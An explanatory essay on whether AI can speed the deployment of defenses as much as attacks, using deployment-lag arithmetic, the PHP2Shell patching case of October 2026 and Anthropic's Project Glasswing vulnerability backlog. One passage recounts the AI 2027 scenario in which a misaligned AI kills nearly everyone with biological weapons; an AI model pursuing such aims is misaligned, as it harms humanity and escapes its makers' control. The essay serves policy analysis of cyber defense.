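# Whether AI can speed up the deployment of defenses as much as it speeds up attacks

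## The dispute, and the steps from a threat to a working defense

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a programme for speeding up technologies that protect people faster than technologies that harm them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, named it in 2023. The protective technologies range from vaccines and air filters to secure software. For all of them, artificial intelligence helps some people find weaknesses and design protections, and helps others attack. But a protection works only once it is in place. Deployment includes all the steps between having a working protection and using it where the threat is: release, purchase, approval, installation and adoption. So far, its pace has been limited by how fast people act, and people who study these risks disagree about whether AI can speed it up as much as it speeds up attacks.

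Much of the evidence comes from computer security, where a vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a change to software that removes the flaw.

### Two views of the race

Those who expect defense to keep up point out that both sides can use the same tools. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, lists understanding code, searching tirelessly in parallel and operating other programs as abilities useful to attackers, and defenders can have all of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees "at least some hope" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that defense could match or outpace AI attacks on computers if people invest in it properly. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends using AI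 for deployment too, with systems that would watch constantly for new attacks and repair weaknesses before an adversary could exploit them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is also optimistic, provided that defenders adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do.

People on the other side doubt that condition. Organizations have to follow procurement rules, wait for maintenance periods and test changes before applying them to machines that others depend on, while a digital attack needs no approval or physical delivery. Ezra and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that writing an exploit now takes minutes or hours instead of days or months, while patching has not become faster and for many critical systems cannot. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that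 defenders also adopt AI tools slowly because they lack ways to assure the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not share. Poorly funded organizations with legacy systems, meaning old equipment or software that is hard or impossible to update, are in the worst position because they face stronger attackers and cannot absorb the AI defenses.

The claim about attackers has good support. Ezra and Zhang report that on 31 August 2026, one operator used a few hundred AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to attack a print-management server that schools and offices use around the world. The agents wrote exploits for two vulnerabilities that had become public four days earlier, and broke into a first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and the total eventually reached 395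 in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot control its use.

The longer trend is harder to interpret. According to figures from the security company Mandiant, which Ezra and Zhang repeat, the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to an attack on it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. In 2025, attacks came on average seven days before disclosure. Ezra and Zhang point out that before AI agents existed, attackers were already exploiting vulnerabilities ahead of the patch. They think AI changes how many people can do this. The average also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody attacked, and attackers have historically used only about six percent of published ones. The evidence on patching is weaker still. Ezra and Zhang's trend line for it mixes half-lives, medians and means from different groups of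 machines, so it gives a rough idea of how slow patching is but is poor evidence of whether the speed has changed.

*Sovereign by necessity* cites IBM's annual study of data breaches for the gains that AI has brought defenders. Organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security lost over two million dollars less per breach on average and contained intrusions sooner. They were probably already better run and better funded, so the tools may account for only part of the difference.

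Amodei holds both views, for different threats. He is hopeful about defense only in computer security. In biology he expects the attacker to keep the advantage for now, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while somebody has to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people very quickly. AI may be equally good at both subjects, but they differ in how much physical work it takes to get a protection to the people who need it.

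### Where d/acc came from

The idea dates from 27 November 2023, when Buterin (2023) published *My techno-optimism* in reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to drive its progress. Buterin shared the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead progress in the right direction. Fortune (2023) covered the essay that week.

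The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older proposal from the effective altruist movement to promote technologies that favor defense and discourage those that favor offense. Buterin included decentralization because he distrusted plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme and opaque power. He divided defensive technology into atoms, which include resilient physical infrastructure and protection against disease, and bits, which he split by whether people can agree on who the attacker is. They can agree when someone breaks into a digital wallet, which falls under cyber defense, but often can't in disputes over misinformation.

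Buterin's passage on pandemics already covered deployment. He wanted outbreaks to be detected automatically, and vaccines or other preventive medicines to be available to people around the world within a month of an outbreak's start. Much of what he specified would save time after the design stage. People could make the vaccine locally and take it as a nasal spray, without a needle or, if necessary, a nurse.

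Critics objected that there might not be enough time to build the defenses. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin described his essay as containing a "big, long listing" of defensive technologies and granted that the critics had a fair point. Such a list matters enormously if powerful AI is fifty years away, but if it is five years away, "Nothing's going to be done that fast." He answered that he gave some probability to five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, so work across the whole span made sense. Anyone who wanted to delay AI could also point to building the defenses as the purpose of the delay.

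By January 2025, the expected dates had moved closer. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called short timelines the most compelling argument against his programme. The version he addressed assumed three years until human-level AI and three more until superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. Critics concluded that speeding up helpful technology was not enough and that someone had to slow down harmful technology. Buterin partly agreed. He preferred legal liability for harm, but if that proved too weak, he would support building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

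Debate over this question intensified with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend) kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin (2025) objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives the leading AI immense new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and joined the debate beneath it.

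A prominent figure in the industry has since come out in support of slowing the threat. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He was thinking mainly of aligning and safeguarding the models, but the same delay would also give people more time to install filters.

### Eight steps

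A defense against a virus and a defense against malicious code pass through roughly the same sequence.

1. Notice the threat. A researcher finds a vulnerability, or a laboratory identifies a new virus.
2. Design a protection. A programmer writes a patch, or biologists work out a vaccine.
3. Test it. The testers need to know that it works and that it breaks nothing else. The most demanding check for software is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program does what its written specification says.
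4. Approve it. A regulator licenses the vaccine, or a maintainer accepts the patch. A maintainer is a person, often a volunteer, who looks after an open-source program and approves changes to it.
5. Produce it. A factory makes doses or devices. With software, this means copying a file.
6. Deliver it, over the internet or by road.
7. Install it. Someone restarts the server, bolts down the equipment or gives the injection.
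8. Keep it working. Filters clog, immunity fades, and new versions of a program bring new flaws.

The division is for convenience, and others divide the process differently. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), for example, has separate stages for confirming that a flaw is real and for deciding which flaw to fix first.

AI can clearly help with the first three steps, which are mostly reading, reasoning and calculation, although a vaccine trial still has to wait for human bodies to respond. Its role in approval is less clear, because AI can prepare the paperwork but a person or an institution has to take responsibility for the decision. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. People would have to trust an AI before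 handing it the decision, and Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists the lack of such trust as one reason well-behaved AI systems might fail to stop dangerous ones. When the protection is a physical object, producing, delivering and installing it requires factories, vehicles and access to buildings.

Officials have begun pushing to speed up the whole sequence. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told company boards to act within months, not years. Aspen Digital, which reported the appeal, says the old routine of finding, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities one after another over weeks and months is fundamentally broken.

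Comparing defenses takes two measurements. Deployment lag is the time from when a protection first exists to when a stated share of the places that need it are using it. The share matters because half of all machines may get a patch within days while the last few never do. The exposure window is the time during which an attack is possible but the protection against it is not yet in place.

The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 shows how much the deployment lag and the exposure window can differ. Microsoft released a patch in March, an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency leaked a month later, and the self-spreading program struck 59 days after the patch came out. On a computer that was still unpatched that day, the deployment lag had reached 59 days and was still growing. The exposure window had been open to ordinary criminals for about a month, and for longer to anyone who had the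 exploit before the leak.

### From a download to an injection

A software-only defense is a protection that its makers can copy and send to equipment already installed, such as a security update that a phone downloads overnight. Producing and delivering the update takes almost no time, and the phone installs it by restarting while the owner sleeps. At the other end of the range, a hardware-dependent defense needs people to make, deliver, install or administer physical things. For a flu vaccination, people have to manufacture each dose, keep it cold in transit and inject it into one person, then repeat the process the following year.

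Many defenses lie somewhere between, depending on how much physical work remains on the day the threat appears. Buterin's essay of January 2025 opens with an imagined pandemic scare in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus, a software update is ready that lets pocket air testers recognize it, while instructions for making a vaccine are still weeks away. The update is quick only because people already own the testers. Conversely, a patch for a controller with no network connection is only software, but a technician still has to drive to the site to install it.

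### The arithmetic of uneven speed-ups

Suppose that the steps run one after another, that step i takes tᵢ days without AI, and that AI makes it sᵢ times as fast. The total time is then

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

A step that AI does not touch has s = 1 and keeps its full length, so it takes up a larger share of the total as the other steps get shorter. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share.

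In a hypothetical case, a hardware-dependent defense takes 10 days to design, 5 to test and 60 to install, and the attack it protects against takes 30 days to prepare. If work on both starts on the same day without AI, the attack is ready on day 30 and the defense is in place on day 75, which leaves an exposure window of 45 days. If AI speeds up everything except installation tenfold, the attack is ready on day 3. Design then takes one day and testing half a day, but installation still takes 60, so the defense is in place on day 61.5. The exposure window grows to 58.5 days, even though the defenders finish almost two weeks sooner.

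In the same calculation, a defender who uses a software-only defense that takes two days to install starts from a much better position. Without AI, the defender finishes on day 17, 13 days ahead of the attacker. With the tenfold speed-up, the attacker finishes on day 3 and the defender on day 3.5, half a day too late. If installation took one day, the defender would finish on day 2.5, half a day before the attacker.

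| Case | Defense in place | Attack ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 60-day installation, no AI | day 75 | day 30 | exposed for 45 days |
| Hardware, 60-day installation, tenfold speed-up elsewhere | day 61.5 | day 3 | exposed for 58.5 days |
| Software, 2-day installation, no AI | day 17 | day 30 | 13 days early |
| Software, 2-day installation, tenfold speed-up elsewhere | day 3.5 | day 3 | half a day late |
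| Software, 1-day installation, tenfold speed-up elsewhere | day 2.5 | day 3 | half a day early |

AI shortens the attack by 27 days and the defense by only 13.5, so the defender loses 13.5 days whether the defense is hardware or software that takes two days to install. The hardware defense was already behind, and its deficit grows by about a third, so saving even a week would not be enough to close it. The software defense goes from a comfortable lead to a narrow loss, which saving a single day could reverse.

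A short formula covers all these cases. Write I for installation time, C for the defensive steps that AI shortens, A for the length of the attack and s for the speed-up that C and A share. Then

exposure window = I + (C − A)/s

and a negative result means that the defender is early. As s grows, the second term fades and the window approaches I, the bare installation time. Here C is 15 and A is 30, so the two-day installation stops being fast enough once the speed-up passes 7.5, and the one-day installation once it passes 15. At twentyfold the defender with a one-day installation is six hours late. The direction of the change depends on A and C. Had the attack needed only 10 days to begin with, less than the 15 of design and testing, AI would have narrowed the hardware window slightly, from 65 days to 60.5.

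If AI made installation ten times faster as well, the hardware window would shrink from 45 days to 4.5. But an attacker working ten times as fast can do in 4.5 days what used to take 45, so the gain is smaller than it seems. Models that follow many vulnerabilities at once give similar results. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), speeding up both sides equally leaves the expected number of open flaws unchanged, while speeding up only the attackers nearly doubles it. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the slower of the defenders' processes sets the limit.

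Several assumptions in the examples are open to challenge, some because they make the defender's position look better than it is and others because they make it look worse. Starting both clocks on the same day is too generous to the defender, as Mandiant's negative averages suggest. If the attacker starts a week earlier, the software defender who was half a day early is six and a half days late. Treating installation as a single event at the end is too harsh on the defender, because a steady 60-day programme protects half its sites by day 31.5. Defenders can also overlap steps, for instance by manufacturing a vaccine during trials, at the risk of having to discard the doses.

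The tenfold speedup for attackers is also an assumption about digital attacks. Amodei expects that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months, even with step-by-step help from an AI. If 12 of the attacker's 30 days were laboratory work that AI could not speed up, the attack would be ready on day 13.8 instead of day 3. The hardware window would then be 47.7 days, barely longer than without AI.

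Installing a defense before the threat appears saves the most time. In Buterin's 2042 scenario, most people do nothing special when the alarm comes and rely on filters and ventilation already in their buildings. Installation may have taken years, but it doesn't delay the response. However, someone must choose and pay for the defense before the threat has appeared. This is possible for air filters, which work against almost anything airborne, but much harder for a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen.

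## PHP2Shell: an emergency software fix in October 2026

PHP is a free programming language for web servers. When someone opens a page on a PHP site, a program on the server builds the page and sends it back. Wikipedia runs on PHP, as do the popular website-building tools WordPress, Drupal and Joomla. About 70 percent of websites whose server language is known use PHP, according to *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026).

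On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency patches for two vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a server without logging in. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site was at risk even if its own code had no mistakes. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), of the security company Wiz, report in *PHP2Shell* that every PHP version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws. Anyone could download the patches for free, so this case shows how fast deployment goes when nobody has to make or transport anything.

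### From the first signs to the second round of patches

- 2024: A developer found the first signs of one of the flaws, but the fix stalled for months. This is the PHP Foundation's own account, as David (2026) reports in *Check Your PHP Version*.
- 1 August 2026: The security company Calif found the first flaw with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit of PHP that OpenAI was paying for.
- 11 August: Calif reported the flaw.
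- 19 August: Researchers at Wiz found flaws independently. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of their own.
- 17 October: The first attack attempts took place, by the dating that Arghire (2026) gives in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- 20 October: Details leaked. The participants had planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October, according to The Hacker News.
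- 21 October: PHP released the patches at about 14:00 UTC, and mass attempts began shortly afterwards.
- 19 November: PHP fixed 17 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical.

The attempts on 17 October are puzzling because they came three days before the known leak. Someone may have leaked the flaw earlier, or an attacker may have found it independently, as Wiz had. Some early requests may also have only looked like the exploit. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoy servers received their first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about 16 hours before the patch. The decoys only record requests and can't be broken into, so they can't show whether the sender had a working exploit.

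### How long each step took

| Step | Dates | Length | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signs to proof of the danger | 2024 to August 2026 | about two years | AI ended the wait |
| Calif's discovery to its report | 1 to 11 August | 10 days | probably |
| Calif's discovery to Wiz's | 1 to 19 August | 18 days | yes |
| Report to patch | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days | testing yes, coordination no |
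| Leak to patch | 20 to 21 October | about a day | no |
| Patch to protection of about half the affected organizations | 21 to 27 October | about a week | no sign of it |

AI made the most difference to discovery. Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of one flaw for two years, but only the research in August proved how dangerous it was. Getting from the old bug to working exploits took two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Once Wiz's researchers understood the process, they could develop and adapt exploits for several applications in hours. Tzadik and colleagues think the work had previously been at the edge of what human researchers could do.

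Calif gives the model less credit, and its staff think that knowing PHP's history mattered more. They used only generally available models and no special tools. Calif's *php2shell* begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier flaw related to PHP's memory limit. Calif's author had followed Esser's work on PHP since childhood. A beginner with the same model might therefore have taken much longer, and the 18 days between Calif's discovery and Wiz's show only how quickly a second team of experts could make the same discovery.

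AI also helped with testing. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage procedure that OpenAI proposed for similar cases after the PHP response. In the first stage, the maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a patch, and use advanced models to search for ways around the patch and for related flaws. This search evidently missed something in October, because one of the critical vulnerabilities that PHP fixed in November came from an incomplete October fix, and the security company depthfirst reported another, nicknamed phpAfterShell, that got around the October patches.

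Most of the 81 days between Calif's discovery and the patch came after the report. The dates do not show how much of that time went to programming and how much to coordination, but the coordination was clearly extensive. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month coalition in which PHP's maintainers led the fixes and release, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others contributed research and prepared protections before disclosure. OpenAI and its partners also brought in the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign governments.

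According to Security Affairs, a researcher reported an earlier PHP flaw on 7 May 2024, and PHP released a fix 30 days later, on 6 June. In 2026 the project had much better tools but took 71 days. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 flaw involved only PHP on Windows, while the 2026 flaws belonged to a family of related errors and affected far more organizations that needed time to prepare. Still, these dates give little sign that AI shortened the time from a report to a public fix.

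Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that however fast AI finds flaws, disclosure still needs people who trust one another. The PHP response depended on that trust. Every company that gets early notice can prepare its customers, but each also adds to the risk of a leak. OpenAI wants to give some participants only the network traces of an attack and others a working exploit, with the maintainers deciding who gets what. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers the process in some ways a model of cooperation, but one that broke down at the critical moment.

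### Protection before the update

Many websites route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which can inspect each request and discard those that resemble an attack before they reach the site's own server. A single new rule can cover every customer who uses the filter, without any work on their part. Installing the defense takes these customers almost no time because they set up the filter long before the threat appeared, much as people in Buterin's imagined pandemic already own air testers.

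Akamai, AWS, Cloudflare, Fastly, Google, Imperva, Microsoft and others helped prepare guidance and ready-made protections for customers who couldn't patch immediately. They could do this only because they knew about the flaws in advance, so the long period of secrecy was useful. It is unclear how many attacks these protections stopped.

A filter is a temporary measure, however, because it has to recognize the malicious request, and an attacker can try to disguise it. PHP's maintainers called updating "the only safe choice". The measures that companies took in October also did not cover all of the November flaws. Some server owners could instead protect themselves by changing a setting, such as by switching off a feature their site did not use, but each owner had to learn about the setting and change it.

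Automatic updates can remove even that work. Small site owners often rent space from a hosting company, which can update PHP for all its customers. On 17 July 2026, WordPress's developers disclosed two vulnerabilities that together let attackers take over a site, and WordPress.org forced automatic updates on affected sites running supported versions. The security company Tenable reports that public exploits appeared within hours and attacks followed within days, so waiting for each owner to act would have been risky.

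No single organization can do the same for PHP. Hosting companies, operating system makers and individual companies each install their own copies, often adapted to their needs. An administrator may have to rebuild the packaged software that contains PHP and then restart the server, because the old version keeps running in memory until the restart. It is also sensible to test the update first. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) mentions outages in November at Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and elsewhere, which suggested that the rush to patch was itself breaking things.

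Others took their systems offline, which was the fastest precaution and the most disruptive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's cyber agency CERT-EU advised organizations to do this, and many sites went offline before the patches came out. The Dutch cybersecurity centre took down its own website. Going offline works immediately and requires no knowledge of the flaw, but users lose the service, as they would in some successful attacks. A newspaper can perhaps manage without its website for a day, but the loss would be more serious for an online pharmacy.

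### How quickly sites updated

The best measurements come from Wiz, which scans its customers' systems. Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) report in a second Wiz article, also titled *PHP2Shell*, that the number of vulnerable machines reachable from the internet had fallen by about 67 percent by 27 October, while the number of organizations with at least one such machine had fallen by 47.9 percent. The second number fell less because an organization counted as affected until it had dealt with all its exposed machines, and an attacker may need only one of them.

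The number of vulnerable machines fell by 67 percent in at most six days, which means it was halving at least every four days. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 of them would still have been vulnerable after a month. The rate probably slowed, because the most attentive owners update first. In 2017, WannaCry spread to many computers that were still unpatched 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. Wiz's published count covers only the first week, so it can't show how long the last machines took to be updated.

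The count is also an imperfect measure of patching, because it includes machines that their owners disconnected or retired, and changes in what Wiz scanned could have affected it. The figures for the web as a whole are probably worse, because Wiz's customers pay for a service that tells them about vulnerable machines, and the owner of a neglected hobby site has no such help.

Few of the exposed vulnerable machines that Wiz saw ran old versions of PHP. The share running PHP 7.3 or earlier fell from 8.3 to 5.7 percent in five days. Combined with the overall decline, this suggests that the number of such machines fell by roughly three quarters, slightly faster than the rest, although the two measurements may not cover exactly the same days. PHP had provided no official fix for these versions, so the owners must have upgraded to a newer one or taken the machines off the internet, unless the scans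 missed them.

The 8.3 percent figure also understates how many servers were out of support. In October, PHP released fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 as source code, which someone still had to build into a working program. In November it fixed nothing older than 8.2, and support for 8.2 ends in December 2026. An organization that relied on the special patch for version 8.1 in October therefore had no official patch for the new flaws in November. Upgrading may mean rewriting old parts of the website, which takes longer than installing a patch. Owners of some equipment, such as certain hospital and factory machines, cannot update it at all.

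### Many attempts, few confirmed break-ins

By the afternoon of 26 October, no successful break-in at an organization was publicly known, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three days earlier, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but they withdrew the statement because they could not confirm how the attackers had got in. Companies do not always notice or disclose break-ins, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that there were none.

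A research group in Delft recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The busiest hour came on the morning of 26 October, five days after the patch, and by then 171 of the addresses had moved from probing to sending code. The number of requests does not measure the attackers' skill, however. Shriki and colleagues watched two versions of one publicly available attack kit, and neither completed the attack on the servers where they saw it.

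The threat was still real. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, set up decoy servers to be easy to attack and recorded 35 takeovers. The security company Trail of Bits had a private exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers under normal load. If someone had published it in the first days, the outcome could have been much worse. Sites were protected partly because it is hard to write an exploit that works on many differently configured servers, and AI makes that easier.

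### Exploits from patches and rumours

A patch for open-source software is public, so anyone can compare the new version with the old one to see which lines changed. A skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the changes and build an exploit for servers still running the old version. Attackers did this long before AI, but it took time and expertise. In November 2026, Google reported finding an AI tool that turns patches into exploits.

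Some attackers may not need the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. A rumour of a serious flaw in one part of a program narrows the search, and an agent can then test one possibility after another. This makes it harder for open-source projects to keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, because their developers usually discuss and change code in public. Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster.

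OpenAI draws a similar lesson. Participants in its proposed procedure would reconsider the release date if details leaked, attacks began or a public code change revealed the flaw. It also warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability. A vague notice to prepare for an emergency PHP update on a certain day is already a clue, but system administrators need some notice to be at work when the patch arrives.

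Defenders have had very little time in recent cases. The AI agents that attacked the print-management server in August started four days after disclosure. Public exploits for WordPress in July appeared within hours. The first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came four days before the patch, making the interval negative, as was Mandiant's average for 2025. These figures measure different things, since a public exploit, an attempted attack and a successful attack are separate events. Severe, famous flaws also attract attackers faster than most.

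PHP2Shell also shows that exploits written quickly may not work reliably. Five hours after the patch, several people had published code that they said would exploit the flaws, but Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) notes that its effectiveness varied. By 27 October, Wiz still had not found a public exploit that worked from start to finish on an arbitrary target. The best exploits apparently remained private for at least six days after the patch was released. Nearly half of the affected organizations in Wiz's data protected themselves in that time, and the rest remained exposed.

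### OpenAI's "Defender's Window"

OpenAI presents the case as proof that AI can find flaws affecting the whole internet before criminals do, and calls the resulting head start a "Defender's Window". The dates support the claim about discovery, since Calif found the first flaw 77 days before the earliest known attack attempt. Without the audit, PHP might have stayed vulnerable until a criminal found the same flaw. The absence of known mass break-ins is also consistent with the head start having helped.

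The claim fails for installation. No official patch was available when the first attempts arrived on 17 October, and ten days later only about half of the affected organizations in Wiz's data were safe. The defenders released nothing that site owners could install until four days after their 77 days had run out. They used part of the time to prepare filters, which may have protected many sites from the day of the release or even earlier, but sites without a filter had to go offline or risk being attacked.

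Releasing the patch sooner might have worked better, and it would have left less time for the secret to get out. If PHP had released it 30 days after the report, as in 2024, it would have come out on 10 September, 37 days before the first known attempt. At the pace that Wiz measured, most exposed machines would have been safe by late September. But an earlier release would also have alerted attackers earlier, perhaps before the filters were ready, and a hurried patch might have missed more of the related flaws.

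Defenders could also have lost their head start before the 77 days were up. Calif used generally available models, so a criminal with similar knowledge of PHP could have used them too. Wiz independently found the flaw only 18 days after Calif did. If attackers had been equally quick, they could have had an exploit two months before the patch. OpenAI expects such findings to increase sharply, and a coalition that spends two months on each one will struggle to keep up.

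In a separate text on its security programme Daybreak, OpenAI writes that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone" and promises to invest in the steps after discovery. Its most ambitious idea is for AI to scan the whole internet continuously and either alert the owners of vulnerable sites or patch the systems itself. OpenAI also asks whether governments and operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to enter and repair systems they are responsible for but can no longer log in to. Either method could cut the time needed to install a fix from a week to minutes. But someone would have to authorize an AI to change millions of servers, and take responsibility for the websites that stopped working afterwards.

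## Project Glasswing: early access for defenders and a backlog of repairs

Calif's researchers found the first PHP2Shell flaw with a model that anyone could buy. Four months earlier, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but offered it only to organizations whose software many others depend on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, and other developers would soon have models just as capable. The partners were supposed to find and fix as many vulnerabilities as they could before then.

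About 50 partners, including Microsoft and Cisco, took part at first. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme that lifts some restrictions for vetted security professionals, and the combined scheme has three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for work that OpenAI would otherwise block.

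Project Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software in the first month. Meanwhile, Anthropic scanned over a thousand open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work in detail, because Anthropic publishes counts of the vulnerabilities it has reported and those maintainers have patched.

### How long the head start lasts

The head start ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model of similar ability appears. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to a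 report by the credit-rating agency Moody's that Poireault (2026) summarizes in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*.

Moody's also measured how long organizations take to install patches. The median was 87 days for vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for the rest. Flaws that defenders find first belong to the second, slower group unless attackers start using them.

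The table covers a hypothetical flaw that a partner finds on the day it gets the model and reports at once. It adds 107 days for installation to three possible times for writing and releasing the patch: the two-week average that Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws, Anthropic's new deadline for maintainers, and its old one.

| Report to patch | Half of cases patched | With a lead of 3 months | With a lead of 6.5 months |
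|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | day 121 | 30 days late | 77 days early |
| 30 days | day 137 | 46 days late | 61 days early |
| 90 days | day 197 | 106 days late | 1 day early |

A lead of six or seven months is roughly long enough to protect half the users of a program if the flaw is found on the first day. If it is found in the third month, defenders have three months less. A lead of three months is too short in every row. But Raschka's figure may be too pessimistic for Glasswing, because he compared open-weight models with closed ones that the public could already use, and the partners had Mythos Preview before the public did. The Moody's figures predate Glasswing, since they come from February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Organizations can also move much faster in an emergency, as about half of those affected by PHP2Shell did within a week.

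A worse problem with the calculation is that attackers don't need an equally good model once the patch is out, because the patch shows them where the flaw was. In the third quarter of 2026, 71 percent of the exploitation tracked by the security company Rapid7 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If attackers take up a flaw that quickly, an organization that needs 107 days to install the patch is exposed for about 100 of them, however long the defenders' lead was. Early access therefore does very little for the people who have to install patches, although it gives defenders time to write them in secret.

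### From a model's report to a released patch

A finding in an open-source program begins as a "candidate", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude finds, before anyone has checked it. By 2 November there were 37,966 candidates.

Six outside security firms check the candidates, prioritizing those that look most serious. They reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent. But they were falling further behind. They had reviewed 5,008 by late August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), so they reviewed 1,368 in ten weeks. Claude produced 11,813 new candidates in the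 same period, nearly nine for each one reviewed.

Even a confirmed flaw may not be reported right away. Only 1,862 of the reports maintainers had received by November had come through the firms. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates, but Anthropic admits that many were real flaws it had lacked the capacity to report.

The remaining 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without the firms' check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. In October, Anthropic turned this into a regular service, OSS Scanner (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers sign up, Anthropic's strongest models scan their code periodically at no charge, and the maintainers sort the results themselves. This removes the wait for the firms' check but adds to the maintainers' backlog.

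The maintainer now has to understand the report, decide whether the flaw matters, write or accept a patch, test it and release it. Anthropic supplies a proposed patch where it can. Meanwhile, it keeps the details secret and publishes only a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding's description. When it later reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. A finding counts as "patched upstream" once the maintainer has released a fix, which is when the 107 days of installation begin.

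### Counting the reports and the repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves these figures. The widely circulated figures for November are 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) takes them from an analysis by the security company VulnCheck.

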